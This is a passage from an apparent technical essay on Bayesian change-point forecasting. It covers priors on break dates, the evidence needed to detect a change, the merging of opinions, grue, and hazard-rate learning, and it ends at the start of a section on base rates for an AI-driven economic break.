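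Even the factor of 1.8 partly reflects a choice of prior. Koop and Potter, following Chib, used a gamma prior with a mean of two disasters a year in the models with no break or one break, and a mean of three in the two-break model. The higher mean suits the early decades but not the last ones. *Hidden Markov Model Applications in Change-Point Analysis* (2012) fits three regimes to the same record, with 3.25 disasters a year until 1886, 1.15 until 1947 and 0.27 after that. For these regimes, the counts are about 5.7 times less probable under the prior with mean three than under the prior with mean two. The difference is smaller for many other pairs of break dates, but using the same prior in every model would probably cancel one break's small advantage over two, and might reverse it.

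Other analyses of the record are divided in the same way. *Dirichlet Process Hidden Markov Multiple Change-point Model* (2015) does not fix the number of breaks in advance and finds one break, around the 41st year, in 77% of 1,000 repeated runs. *Approximate simulation-free Bayesian inference for multiple changepoint models with dependence within segments* (2010) finds two breaks most likely. Its prior has a mean of three breaks and makes two breaks 1.5 times as likely as one before any data are considered. *Efficient model exploration with the integrated nested Laplace approximation* (2026) uses a plot of the cumulative number of disasters to identify a change of trend by 1890 and "possibly" another by 1945.

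A Bayes factor compares only the models included in the analysis. The trillions in the table are evidence against a constant rate, but Koop and Potter's comparison leaves out a third possibility, a gradual decline. *Locally adaptive smoothing with Markov random fields and shrinkage priors* (2015) fits the same record with curves whose shape depends on the prior for year-to-year changes. Two common priors, the normal and the Laplace, allow too little room for large jumps and produce a gradual decline. The horseshoe prior, which makes most changes tiny but allows a few very large ones, produces a steep drop in the late 1880s. The paper favors the steep drop partly because safety regulation changed at about that time, which is information not contained in the counts.

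### A prior that moves the break to the last year

The priors in the first rows of the table treat dates evenly. Chib's model, which had become the most popular Bayesian approach in economics, instead gives each regime a constant probability of continuing for another year and puts a prior on that probability. For the one-break model of the coal data, the prior implies an average chance of about 1.2% a year that the regime will end. But it also gives considerable weight to chances very close to zero, so on its own it implies a 76% probability that the first regime will last at least 111 years.

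That conflicts with the assumption of exactly one break in a 112-year record. Under this assumption, the first regime has to end by the 111th year, so all the probability of longer regimes moves to that year. This produces the spike of 0.76 on the last possible date, which does not reflect a belief that mining changed at the end of 1961.

In the one-break model, the spike barely affects the estimated date, because the evidence for a break around 1890 is overwhelming. Chib's prior and the uniform prior give essentially the same posterior. But Chib's prior gives the years around 1890 only about a fifth as much probability as the uniform prior does, so its marginal likelihood is lower by about the same factor, 4.9.

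The two-break model has the same kind of spike, and there it does affect the result. The data place the first break near 1890 but give only weak evidence about a second, so the posterior for the second break keeps a huge spike at the end of the record. The forecast therefore relies on the post-break prior. Before any data, that prior gives a 69% chance of two or more disasters in a year, and a break so late leaves only one year of data, which is too little to lower that chance to the level of the preceding decades.

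Koop and Potter got the forecasts reported earlier (above 1/3 under Chib's prior and roughly 1/5 under uniform priors) by averaging the one-break and two-break models, weighting each by its posterior probability. The two forecasts use the same 112 counts and the same priors on the disaster rates, and differ only in the prior on when breaks occur. Koop and Potter could not exactly reproduce Chib's published results for two breaks, so the size of the gap between the forecasts applies to their version of his model.

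Uniform priors can have a milder form of the same problem. A natural way to place two breaks is to draw the first date evenly from the record and then draw the second evenly from the years that remain. If the first break comes late, few years remain for the second, so the second break's probability is concentrated near the end of the record. In a 112-year record, the last possible date for the second break gets 4.8% of the probability and the earliest gets less than 0.01%. A researcher could easily use this prior believing that it favours no date.

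### Letting breaks fall outside the record

Koop and Potter attribute these problems to the requirement that a fixed number of breaks occur within the record, so they drop it. In their version for the coal data, the first break is equally likely in any of the first 110 years, and the second is equally likely in any of the 110 years after the first, even if that puts it after the record ends in 1962. As a result, prior probability doesn't build up at the end of the record. If the second break falls after 1962, the record contains only one, so the model can be used to compare one break with two, and it gives them practically equal prior weight.

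The posterior for the second break then has a substantial flat part from 1963 to about 2000, where the model amounts to a single break near 1890. The flat part ends around 2000 because the second break must come within 110 years of the first. The record contains no data from those years, so the flat part reflects only the prior and is not evidence about when mining would change next.

In a 2007 revision of their paper, Koop and Potter tested the remedy on artificial data. They generated 100 observations with no break, each equal to half the previous one plus random noise. A model that had to place one break inside the series estimated that fraction at less than 0.2 by the end. Because the model gave some probability to late breaks, which leave little data for the new regime, the prior pulled the estimate towards zero. A model that gave the break an even chance of falling outside the series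 produced estimates close to the true value of 0.5.

Koop and Potter found a similar pattern in American economic growth from 1947 to 2006. The data strongly favour one break in the early 1980s, when growth became much steadier, over no break, with a Bayes factor of about 80 billion. When they allowed a second break but did not require it to fall within the sample period, the model gave a 96.5% probability that it fell outside. When they required it to fall within the period, the forecast for the next quarter became about 25% more uncertain, because the model gave some weight to a recent break for which there was little evidence.

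The remedy still requires choosing how long regimes can last. In the general version, the longest possible regime is *c* times the length of the record. With a *c* of 2 and a single break, the prior probability that the record contains no break is 50%, and smaller values of *c* make breaks within it more likely. Koop and Potter suggest estimating *c* from the data. For the coal record, the best value was 1/2, with a log marginal likelihood of −176.71, which they describe as better than under any of the other priors. However, that figure is for the value of *c* that best fit the data, not an average over the possible values, and the corresponding marginal likelihood is only 1.05 times that of the simple one-break model. A record with one clear break and perhaps a second contains very little information about how often breaks occur.

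## When do data override the prior on a break?

Enough data will outweigh almost any prior on a break that has already happened, as they do for the coal mines around 1890. The amount needed depends on how far the prior is from the desired confidence and how sharply the new regime differs from the old one.

### Evidence per observation

Bayes' rule multiplies odds, so on a logarithmic scale it becomes addition. If the observations are independent and the forecaster knows both regimes' distributions, each observation adds one term to the log-odds of a break. The term is the logarithm of the observation's probability after a break divided by its probability without one. Some terms are positive and others negative. Their average after a real break is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, *D*. It measures how much more surprising the new data are, on average, to someone who still believes in the old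 regime than to someone who knows the new one. *Sequential (Quickest) Change Detection* (2021) notes that the average term is positive after a change and negative before it, so the log-odds tend to drift in the right direction. Dividing the distance by the average step gives a rule of thumb:

**observations needed ≈ (target log-odds − prior log-odds) / *D***

Suppose a machine fills bags of flour, and its average fill may have risen by δ standard deviations at a known moment, such as when its nozzle was changed. A bag that weighs *x* standard deviations more than the old average adds δ*x* − δ²/2 to the log-odds of a break, and *D* is δ²/2, or 0.5 for a shift of one standard deviation. With that shift, a bag at the new average multiplies the odds of a break by 1.65, one at the old average multiplies them by 0.61, and one halfway between leaves them unchanged.

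A probability of 95% is odds of 19 to 1, or log-odds of 2.94 in natural logarithms. A prior of 10% has log-odds of −2.20, so the data must add 5.14 to reach 95%. That takes about 10 bags if each adds 0.5. The table gives the number of observations needed for other priors and shifts.

| Prior probability of a break | Shift of 1 SD | Shift of 0.5 SD | Shift of 0.2 SD |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10 | 41 | 257 |
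| 0.01 | 15 | 60 | 377 |
| 0.001 | 20 | 79 | 493 |
| 0.000001 | 34 | 134 | 838 |

The number of observations needed to establish a break depends on the logarithm of the prior probability and is inversely proportional to the square of the shift's size. Cutting the prior from 10% to 0.1% roughly doubles that number, but a shift one fifth as large multiplies it by 25. Someone who doubts a large shift can therefore be convinced with far fewer observations than someone who already thinks a small one is likely.

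These are averages, and luck matters when there are few bags. After 10 bags, a forecaster who started at 10% has only about an even chance of being above 95%. It takes 28 bags to raise that chance to 95%. The probability first passes 95% after about 12 bags on average. *Quickest Change Detection* (Veeravalli and Banerjee, 2012) derives such waiting times from Wald's identity, which states that the expected total gain at stopping equals the average gain per observation times the expected number of observations. The last bag usually carries the total somewhat past the target, which adds one or two bags to the average wait.

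### Unknown dates and unknown sizes

The rule of thumb assumes that the forecaster already knows a lot, including the date of the break. Spreading the prior over 100 equally likely dates adds at most log 100, or 4.6, to the distance, which is about nine more bags for a shift of one standard deviation. A similar logarithm appears in *A Bayesian framework for change-point detection with uncertainty quantification* (Berlind, Cappello and Madrid Padilla, 2025), which gives a condition for its model to date a shift in the average about as accurately as theory allows. For a single series of length *T*, the length of the shorter regime times the squared shift must be much larger than log *T*.

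Not knowing the two regimes' parameters can delay detection far more, especially when there is little data from the old regime to compare against. Ross tested a chart that uses no prior and estimates the means and variances on both sides of the break from the data. He set it to give one false alarm per 500 observations on average. A shift of one standard deviation took 17.5 observations to detect if it followed 100 observations of the old regime, but 64 if it followed only 25. For a shift of a quarter of a standard deviation, the delays were 342 and 436. Without a shift, the chart would have given a false alarm after about 500 observations, so after the shorter record the small shift barely affected when the alarm came.

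Ross found the same for waiting times between events. When the rate of events doubled, his chart needed about 30 more events to detect the change if 100 events had come before it, and 127 if only 25 had.

### Detection delay

Engineers who monitor a process face a trade-off between slow alarms and false ones. Shiryaev handled it by minimising the probability of a false alarm plus a fixed penalty for each observation of delay. His solution is to raise an alarm when the posterior probability of a change reaches a fixed threshold. *On the Informativeness of Measurements in Shiryaev's Bayesian Quickest Change Detection* (2019) describes how this threshold also limits false alarms. If the prior and the distributions before and after the change are right, an alarm at 95% has less than a 5% chance of being false.

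In this setting the prior can do some of the detecting. *Asymptotically Optimal Pointwise and Minimax Quickest Change-point Detection for Dependent Data* (2015) derives a lower bound on the average delay for a very small permitted false-alarm probability α:

**delay ≥ |log α| / (*D* + *d*), where *d* = −log(1 − *H*)**

For small hazards, *d* is almost equal to the hazard rate *H*. With a hazard of 1% and a shift of one standard deviation, *d* is 0.01 and *D* is 0.5, so the hazard barely shortens the delay. For a shift of 0.2 standard deviations, *D* is only 0.02, and the same hazard shortens the delay by a third. This reduction comes from the constant hazard rather than the data, because the passage of time alone moves the monitor towards an alarm. The fixed prior of Yang and colleagues would remove this effect.

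Lorden (1971), in *Procedures for reacting to a change in distribution*, studied how to detect a change without a prior on its date. He looked for the rule with the shortest worst-case average delay among those that average at least γ observations before a false alarm. For large γ, the shortest possible delay is about log γ divided by *D*, which *Quickest Change Detection in Discrete-Time in Presence of a Covert Adversary* (2026) restates. According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, Lorden showed that Page's CUSUM chart reaches this limit as false alarms become rarer, and Moustakides later proved that the chart is exactly optimal.

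Lorden's formula closely resembles the rule of thumb, with log γ in place of the distance in log-odds. For a shift of one standard deviation and a γ of 500, the delay is about 12 observations. Making false alarms a thousand times rarer adds 14 observations, as does making the prior odds a thousand times smaller in the rule of thumb. An engineer who would rather not use a prior must still choose γ, and a large γ delays the alarm just as a low prior would.

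Small shifts take a long time to detect under either approach. Veeravalli and Banerjee show a simulated series in which the average rises by a tenth of a standard deviation at observation 500. The change is invisible in a plot of the data. The posterior probability of a change, computed with Shiryaev's method, passes their 80% threshold only around observation 1,000.

### The same evidence for people with different priors

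Suppose Anna gives a break a prior probability of 0.1% and Ben gives it 10%, and they agree on what the data would look like with and without one. Each observation then changes their log-odds by the same amount, so Ben's odds are always 111 times Anna's. Their probabilities can still converge. If the data raise Anna's odds to 100 to 1, Ben's are 11,100 to 1, and both probabilities are above 99%.

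The table shows what happens after a real shift of one standard deviation, if each observation adds the average amount of evidence.

| Observations since the break | Anna | Ben | Gap in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1% | 10% | 10 |
| 5 | 1.2% | 58% | 56 |
| 10 | 13% | 94% | 81 |
| 15 | 64% | 99.5% | 35 |
| 20 | 96% | 99.96% | 4 |

Shared evidence at first widens the gap between Anna's and Ben's probabilities of a break. After 10 observations, Ben is nearly sure of the break and Anna still thinks it unlikely, although neither has made a mistake. An onlooker could easily conclude that one of them was ignoring the evidence. The gap closes only once the evidence is strong enough to make Anna nearly sure too.

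If there has been no break, the gap between the two probabilities shrinks from the start, because both are already low and fall further. Ten typical observations from the old regime would lower Ben's probability of a break from 10% to 0.07%.

Rare events provide evidence much more slowly. Suppose a break may have raised the yearly chance of some disaster from 0.1% to 1%. The probability of a year without a disaster is 99.9% at the lower rate and 99% at the higher one, so a quiet year reduces the odds of the higher rate by less than 1%. Halving those odds takes about 77 quiet years. A single disaster multiplies them by ten, which offsets the evidence from about 250 quiet years. If the rate really has risen, someone who starts with a 10% probability that it has will need more than 360 years on average to reach 95%. For such events, people with different priors will not come to agree within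 a lifetime just by watching whether disasters occur.

An epidemic model shows the difference between strong and weak signals in a more realistic setting. In *Detecting Changes in the Transmission Rate of a Stochastic Epidemic Model*, Huang, Morsomme and colleagues (2022) used only counts of new cases to estimate when the rate of infection per contact had changed. They simulated two epidemics, each with 12 case counts. In one, the transmission rate dropped abruptly twice and ended at less than half its original level. In the other, it varied smoothly, and the counts looked much more like those of an epidemic with a constant rate.

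They then analysed both epidemics using three priors on the chance that a change follows a period without one, with means of 50%, 17% and 9%. All three gave similar results for the abrupt epidemic. For the smooth one, the probabilities of a change in each period depended on the prior. The prior with the lowest mean gave fewer false signals and was the most likely to pick out the true changes.

That prior was also the firmest of the three. It carried as much weight as 55 earlier periods, several times the number in the record, so the data could barely change it. It performed well in a simulation where Huang and colleagues knew the truth, but a firm prior that gives a break low probability could also make the analysis miss a real change.

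Huang and colleagues also applied the model to the 2014 Ebola outbreak in Guéckédou, Guinea. It placed the most likely changes in March, when schools closed, and in August, when borders closed. It found no change in October, when the government banned countrywide celebrations of Eid, and the researchers suggest that the ban may have had less effect. They compared priors only on the simulated epidemics, so it is unclear whether a different prior would have detected a change in October.

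### The merging of opinions

In 1962, David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved a general theorem about people like Anna and Ben. In the theorem, the distance between their forecasts is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same future event. Suppose every event with zero probability for Ben also has zero probability for Anna. Mathematicians then call Anna's beliefs absolutely continuous with respect to Ben's. As QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions* explains, Anna is then certain that the distance will shrink to zero as they observe the same data. If Ben's beliefs are also absolutely continuous with respect to Anna's, he is certain of it too.

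*Information and Learning in Economic Theory* (2022) illustrates the theorem with two people who watch flips of a coin of unknown bias. Suppose Anna considers every bias equally likely and Ben has a beta prior (parameters 9 and 1) with a mean of 90% heads. After 100 flips with 30 heads, Anna expects about 30% of future flips to be heads and Ben expects about 35%. After 10,000 flips with 3,000 heads, their expectations differ by less than a tenth of a percentage point.

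Parmigiani (2012), in *The Contributions of David Blackwell to Bayesian Decision Theory*, sums up the condition by saying that the agents must be "not too opinionated". *Merging and testing opinions* (2014) proves that this condition, absolute continuity, is essentially necessary for merging. The simplest violation is a prior of exactly zero on a break. Any Bayes factor times zero is zero, so no evidence could change the mind of someone who held that prior.

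Change-point models can violate the condition in a less obvious way. Suppose Anna runs the online algorithm with the hazard fixed at 0.001 and Ben runs it with the hazard fixed at 0.01. Anna is certain that, over an endless record, breaks will come once in 1,000 steps on average, while Ben is certain they will come once in 100. Each gives zero probability to what the other considers certain, so the theorem does not apply. However many past breaks they have both seen, Ben will start with about ten times Anna's odds of a break whenever a new reading looks odd. If they instead spread their priors over all possible hazards, the past breaks would gradually bring their estimates together.

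Even where the condition holds, the theorem sets no limit on how long convergence takes, and the disaster example shows how long it can be. *Asymptotic uniqueness in long-term prediction* (2023) also stresses that, on the Bayesian reading, the theorem concerns only a forecaster's own beliefs about whether the forecasts will converge. Anna and Ben may each be certain that their forecasts will converge, but this does not guarantee convergence if the world behaves in a way to which both had given zero probability.

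### Disagreement about what the evidence means

The theorem covers predictions of future data, but people often care about something they can't observe directly, such as whether a break occurred. *Fragility of asymptotic agreement under Bayesian learning* (Acemoglu, Chernozhukov and Yildiz, 2016) shows that even a little doubt about how the data relate to a hidden cause can leave people disagreeing about that cause for ever, although they agree completely about future data.

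They explain this doubt with the example of a search for a secret nuclear weapons programme. Radioactive residue at one site is strong evidence for a programme, and residue at three sites looks conclusive. But if inspectors found residue everywhere in the country, they would begin to suspect that the test was not detecting what it should. So past some point, more positive results make the programme less credible.

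Their main example has two possible states and a signal with two values, and it applies easily to breaks. Suppose Anna gives a break a probability of 1/3 and Ben gives it 2/3, and both watch an indicator that reads high or low. Anna expects 70% of readings to be high after a break and 30% without one. Ben expects 72% and 28%. Each is 99% sure that their own percentages are right to within half a percentage point, and leaves a 1% chance that the indicator is unrelated to breaks and could read high any share of the time in the long run.

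If 70% of readings are high in the long run, this confirms Anna's expectation and she becomes practically certain of a break. With enough readings, Ben can tell 70% from 72%, so he concludes that the indicator is uninformative and returns to his prior of 2/3. If the long-run figure is 72%, Ben becomes practically certain of a break and Anna returns to her prior of 1/3. If it is 75%, both return to their priors. Whatever the figure, they end up at least a third apart, although they agree on how often the indicator will read high in future. Each also expects this from the start, because each is nearly sure of learning the truth and nearly sure that the other will not.

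Acemoglu and colleagues prove that, in any model where two people know exactly what the signals mean, adding an arbitrarily small amount of doubt about that meaning can make the two almost certain to end up with very different beliefs.

But the result depends on the form of the doubt. In the example, Anna and Ben each treat all frequencies outside a sharply bounded range as equally improbable. Acemoglu and colleagues also consider doubt that tails off smoothly around the expected frequency. If the tails are thin, like those of a normal distribution, the disagreement vanishes as the doubt shrinks. If they are fat, like those of a Pareto distribution, some disagreement remains, and how much depends on how differently the two people read the signals. Suppose both start with a 50% probability of a break, the tails fall off with the square of the distance, and one expects 65% high readings after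 a break while the other expects 85%. If one of them is right about the frequency, that person ends up near 100% and the other at about 86%. With expectations of 70% and 72%, the lasting gap is about 0.2 percentage points.

They also show that when the doubt is small, people's beliefs stay close for a long time before they diverge. In the sharp-edged example, if 14 of the first 20 readings are high, Anna and Ben both put the probability of a break above 99%. If 70% of readings are still high after that, Ben's probability stays above 90% after 10,000 readings and falls to about 67% only by 20,000. The period of agreement is much shorter when their expectations differ more. If Ben had expected 85% high readings after a break and 15% without one, his probability would be down to about 77% after 100 readings.

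## Can past data say anything about a break that has not happened yet?

All the evidence weighed so far came from observations made after a possible break, but no such observations exist yet for a future break.

Suppose that on New Year's Eve the river town's engineer compares the hypothesis that the river's present regime will never end with the hypothesis that it will end tomorrow. Both imply a 5% chance of a flood in every year already on record, so both give the whole record the same probability, whatever it contains. The Bayes factor is exactly 1, so even a 10,000-year record would leave the engineer's prior odds unchanged. The probability of a second break in the coal-mining model was flat in the years after 1962 for the same reason.

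Past data can still change the probability of a future break by ruling out other hypotheses. Suppose a forecaster gives a 50% probability to no break ever and spreads the other 50% evenly over the next 100 years, at 0.5% a year. Sixty years pass, and the data show clearly that no break has occurred. The remaining hypotheses originally had a total probability of 70%, with 50% for no break ever and 20% for the 40 years left. Dividing by 70% makes their probabilities add up to one again. The probability of no break ever rises from 50% to 71%, and the probability of a break next year rises from 0.5% to 0.71%. The probability that a break will ever come falls from 50% to 29%, but no break ever is still 100 times as probable as a break next year.

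### The same result in the online algorithm

In the algorithm of Adams and MacKay, the same fact appears in the probability of run length zero, which always equals a constant hazard *H*. They do not state this, but it follows from their steps. Multiply each run length's weight by the probability it gave to the new observation, and call the sum of these products *S*. A share *H* of *S* goes to run length zero and the rest goes to longer run lengths, so

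**P(run length zero | data) = *H* × *S* / (*H* × *S* + (1 − *H*) × *S*) = *H***

The data enter only through *S*, which cancels, so the probability of a break just before the next observation does not depend on them. For the counts 0, 0, 0, 0, 3, 3 and a hazard of 0.01, the algorithm gave a 49% probability that a break had already happened. The probability of a break between the sixth and seventh years is only 1%, and it would be the same if all six counts had been zero.

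If the hazard varies with the age of the regime, *S* no longer cancels. The probability of a break is then the average of the hazards at different ages, weighted by the probability of each age. In the earlier example, regimes are equally likely to last any whole number of years from 1 to 10. If the data leave a forecaster evenly split on whether a regime is in its first or ninth year, the probability that it ends that year is the average of 1/10 and 1/2, or 30%. The forecaster can use the data to estimate the regime's age, but the hazard at each age still depends on the prior on regime lengths.

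A forecaster therefore cannot avoid the problem by declining to take a view on when breaks occur. *The Contribution of Structural Break Models to Forecasting Macroeconomic Series* (Bauwens, Koop and colleagues, 2011) points out that a noninformative prior on the timing of breaks cannot supply the probability of a break during the forecast period.

### Green and grue emeralds

The philosopher Nelson Goodman described a version of this problem in *Fact, Fiction, and Forecast* (1955). He invented the word "grue" for things that are green if examined before a certain date and blue otherwise. Every emerald examined before that date has been green, so every one has also been grue. These observations fit "all emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" equally well, but the two generalisations imply different colours for emeralds first examined after it.

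Goodman's definition of "grue" does not require any emerald to change colour. The philosopher Elliott Sober uses a simpler definition, in which a thing is grue if it is green before now and blue from now on. Under this definition, "All emeralds are grue" is a break hypothesis with today as the date of the break.

Sober's *No Model, No Inference* (1994) uses Bayes' rule to work through the problem. "All emeralds are green" and "all emeralds are grue" both imply that the emeralds examined so far are green, so both have a likelihood of one. Suppose their prior probabilities are 20% and 0.2%, and the prior probability of the observations is 25%. Bayes' rule then multiplies the probability of each generalisation by four, to 80% and 0.8%. The observations raise the probability of both, whereas Goodman held that they confirm only the first. "All green" is still 100 times as probable as "all grue",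 and that ratio comes entirely from the priors.

Sober also separates generalisations from predictions. He imagines filling an urn with 1,000 balls taken at random from a source that is half red and half green. Someone draws 250 balls and all are green. This makes it more probable that the whole urn is green, but according to Sober the chance that the next ball is green is still one half. That is exactly right if drawn balls stay out of the urn, but Sober has them put back, so the same green ball can come up again and the chance rises to about 60%. His main point still holds, because a long run of green makes the next unseen ball more likely to be green only if the process that coloured the balls linked their colours.

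For emeralds, the link could be a shared physical structure that fixes their colour. Someone who believes in such a structure has a reason to expect the next emerald to be green, but the belief already includes an assumption about the future. Sober thinks every solution needs such an assumption. In his view, the simplicity of "green" would justify the prediction only if some fact about the world made the simpler hypothesis more probable. He also rejects Goodman's own solution, which favours words that people have long used in successful predictions, because a history of word use only describes the past.

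These arguments are easy to overstate. Equal likelihoods leave the prior odds unchanged rather than making them even, so someone who gives grue one chance in a million can keep that figure. A grue-like hypothesis also exists for every future date, and their probabilities cannot add up to more than one, so most of them must be very small. Goodman's argument supports neither a forecaster who gives a break next year a substantial probability because nothing in the record excludes it, nor one who treats the length of the record as enough to exclude a break. The engineer who has checked that nobody plans to build upstream is in a better position than either forecaster, because she has information about what causes breaks.

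Sober doubts that a hypothesis can have an objective prior probability unless it describes a possible outcome of a chance process, and he knows of no such process that produces laws of nature. Breaks may be easier to handle, because when a record contains several of them, a forecaster can model them as outcomes of a chance process and estimate its rate.

### Learning the hazard from past breaks

*Bayesian Online Learning of the Hazard Rate in Change-Point Problems* (Wilson, Nassar and Gold, 2010) estimates the hazard this way because predictions can depend strongly on a value fixed in advance. For example, a hazard of 0 rules out breaks, so the forecast pools the whole record. With a hazard of 0.9 in Adams and MacKay's version, the prior for a new regime gets 90% of the weight in every forecast, and the data can affect only the remaining 10%.

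Instead of one fixed hazard, Wilson and colleagues start with a beta distribution over all hazards from 0 to 1. A beta prior with parameters 1 and 9, written Beta(1, 9), works as if the forecaster had already seen one break in ten steps. When past breaks are visible, updating it only requires counting:

**estimated hazard = (prior breaks + observed breaks) / (prior steps + observed steps)**

Suppose two forecasters watch the same series, in which a break occurs at 2% of steps. One starts with a Beta(1, 9) prior on the hazard, with mean 0.1, and the other with a Beta(1, 999) prior, with mean 0.001.

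| Observed record | Estimate from Beta(1, 9) | Estimate from Beta(1, 999) | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.1 | 0.001 | 100 |
| 2 breaks in 100 steps | 0.027 | 0.0027 | 10 |
| 20 breaks in 1,000 steps | 0.021 | 0.011 | 2 |
| 200 breaks in 10,000 steps | 0.020 | 0.018 | 1.1 |

After 100 steps the estimates are still tenfold apart, although both forecasters saw the same two breaks. The second forecaster's estimate moves slowly because Beta(1, 999) counts as much as 1,000 earlier steps of data, not because its starting hazard is low. A third forecaster with Beta(0.01, 9.99) also starts at 0.001, but this prior counts as much as only ten steps, so the same two breaks raise the estimate to 0.018. Choosing a prior on the hazard therefore means deciding both how common breaks are and how much data it should take to change that opinion.

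Learning about the hazard from past data is consistent with the result about run length zero. For any given hazard, the probability of a break at the next step equals that hazard, whatever the data. When the hazard is uncertain, the overall probability of a break is the average of the possible hazards, weighted by their current probabilities. Past breaks affect the forecast only by changing those weights, so they have no effect if the forecaster is already certain of the hazard.

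### Breaks that nobody saw directly

Most records do not mark the breaks, so the program has to infer them from the same noisy data. It then needs to track the number of past breaks as well as the run length, because histories with the same current run length can contain different numbers of breaks. The formula still works if the expected number of breaks replaces the observed number. But the expected number depends on the prior, because a forecaster who thinks breaks are rare will attribute more of the jumps in the data to chance.

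Ambiguous data can push two estimates of the hazard further apart even when both forecasters reason correctly, much as Anna's and Ben's probabilities diverged before they converged. For the six counts, with the same gamma prior on the rates as before, the expected number of breaks among the five gaps between years is 1.27 with Beta(1, 9) and 0.09 with Beta(1, 999). The estimated hazards become 0.15 and 0.0011, so the ratio between them grows from 100 to about 140. If both forecasters had known that there was exactly one break, the ratio would have fallen to 67.

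### A hazard that can itself change

Wilson and colleagues let the hazard change over time, so that breaks can be rare in one period and frequent in the next. Suppose a record of 100 steps contains two visible breaks, both in the last ten steps. With a constant hazard and a Beta(1, 9) prior, the estimate is again 0.027. If the hazard jumped just before those ten steps and the new hazard has its own Beta(1, 9) prior, the estimate depends only on those steps and is 3/20, or 0.15. The record is about 20 times as probable under a jump at that date as under a constant hazard, though someone who picked the date after looking at the record would have to discount this figure.

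Jumps in the hazard also need a rate. A program can learn that rate from earlier jumps, and can add further levels in the same way, but somebody has to supply a prior at the top level that the program does not learn. Each extra level has less data to learn from, because a long series may contain dozens of breaks but only one or two jumps in the hazard.

### Learning what breaks do

The hazard describes how often breaks occur, but a forecast also needs the risk after a break. *Forecasting and Estimating Multiple Change-Point Models* (Koop and Potter, 2004) considers regimes that begin only after the record ends. If the priors for different regimes are independent, the posterior for a future regime is the same as its prior. Koop and Potter instead use a hierarchical prior, under which regimes share some unknown parameters. The lengths of past regimes then inform estimates of the lengths of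 future ones, and a new regime's parameters can depend on those of the regime before it.

In *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (working paper 2004, *Review of Economic Studies* 2006), Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann also use past regimes to infer what the next one may look like. They assume that the parameters of every regime come from a common distribution, and they estimate its centre and spread from the regimes seen so far. The more alike those regimes were, the narrower the distribution and the more precise the forecast for the period after a new break.

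They tested the method on the interest rate of three-month US Treasury bills. They found six breaks in the monthly data from July 1947 to December 1997, which gave them seven regimes to learn from. They then forecast the rate for each of the next 60 months, averaging over the possibilities of no new break, one new break at any date, and several new breaks. The no-break case received less weight for months further ahead.

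The typical error (root mean squared error) was 1.36 percentage points. Three standard methods that do not model future breaks had larger errors: 2.06 points for a model fitted to the full record, 2.00 for one fitted to the latest five years, and 2.04 for one that gradually discounted older data.

Interest rates fell steeply after 2000, and a separate analysis of the later data suggested a break at about that time. Pesaran and colleagues also ran a version of their model that assumed no new breaks. In 2001 and 2002, the actual rate fell outside that version's central 90% forecast range about two thirds of the time. It was never outside the same range for the version that allowed for breaks. But all 60 forecasts started from December 1997 and share the same fall in rates, so they are much weaker evidence than 60 independent successes would be.

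Bauwens and colleagues ran a much broader test on 60 American economic series from 1959 to 2011. Their break models included those of Pesaran and colleagues and a version of Koop and Potter's. A break model had the smallest typical error in 85% of the quarterly series for forecasts one quarter ahead, and in 67% of the monthly series for forecasts one month ahead. The margins were mostly below 5%, and the average difference was not statistically significant.

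The ranking reversed when Bauwens and colleagues scored the whole forecast distribution by the probability it had given to the actual outcome. Models without breaks came first in roughly 80% of the quarterly series and 95% of the monthly ones at the same horizons, though again the average differences were not significant. Many of the top-ranked models used a moving window of recent data, which discards an old regime without estimating when it ended. Bauwens and colleagues suggest that the two kinds of model centre their forecasts in about the same place and differ mainly in how widely they spread them. Modelling future breaks therefore does not guarantee better forecasts, at least over short horizons, and no single method was best for all the series.

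The post-break prior matters more over longer forecast horizons. *An Alternative Bayesian Approach to Structural Breaks in Time Series Models* (van den Hauwe, Paap and van Dijk, 2011) uses a model in which new parameters are drawn from a "baseline prior" at each break. With a constant break probability π per step, the chance that the current parameters still hold after *h* steps is (1 − π)^*h*, and the baseline prior gets the remaining weight. If π is 1% a month, the baseline prior has more than half the weight after 69 months. Over several decades, the forecast depends almost entirely on that prior.

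### When breaks are few or of a new kind

A forecaster can learn the baseline prior from past regimes, as Pesaran and colleagues do, but each regime supplies only one set of parameters. Van den Hauwe and colleagues warn that with few breaks there may be "little updating", which would leave the learned distribution close to the one the forecaster started with. Fifty years of monthly interest rates provide about 600 observations of the rate but only seven regimes. Pesaran and colleagues still need a prior for how long a future regime will last.

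More breaks would help with this, but not with Goodman's problem, which also applies to the hazard. "Breaks always come twice in 100 steps" and "breaks come twice in 100 steps until today and 50 times in 100 from tomorrow" give every past record the same probability. To use past breaks, a forecaster has to assume that the process producing them will continue. This is a continuity hypothesis about breaks, and the record of breaks cannot support it over a change that begins tomorrow.

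The assumption is weakest for a new kind of break. Suppose the engineer wants the yearly chance that someone paves the hills upstream, and a chronicle of the valley records no paving in the 1,000 years before asphalt arrived. If those years count as observed steps, the estimate from a Beta(1, 9) prior falls from 10% to 0.10% and the estimate from Beta(1, 999) falls from 0.1% to 0.05%, so the two nearly agree. If the years are excluded because nobody could have paved the hills then, the estimates stay at 10% and 0.1%. The chronicle doesn't show whether to count those years. Anyone who counts historical breaks to estimate the chance of one caused by AI has to make the same choice.

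## Where could a prior probability of an AI-driven break come from?

No historical record contains a break caused by AI, so a base rate for one has to come from counting other events and arguing that they are similar enough. Forecasters have counted accelerations of the world economy, the years it took to reach other hard technical goals, and sudden jumps in particular technologies. Their estimates for this century range from far below 1% to above 40%, and much of that spread comes from decisions they make before counting.

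### Accelerations in world economic growth

In *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes* (1998), the economist Robin Hanson described world output since two million BC as a series of "growth modes", each with its own constant doubling time. A faster mode starts small inside the old economy and eventually outgrows it. His preferred model has three modes.

| Mode | Doubling time | Became dominant | Doublings of world output |
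|---|---|---|---|
| Hunting | 224,000 years | 2 million BC | 8.9 |
| Farming | 909 years | 4856 BC | 7.6 |
| Industry | 6.3 years | 2020 | more than 9.2 |

The doubling time fell more than a hundredfold at each transition, but hunting and farming ended after similar numbers of doublings. To date the next transition, Hanson assumed it would resemble the earlier ones. If industry had lasted as many doublings as hunting or farming, it would have ended in 1976 or 1996. When he counted only growth in each mode's own part of the economy while that part was the largest, the dates became 2067 and 2075. On the same assumption, output in the new mode would double every one to three weeks.

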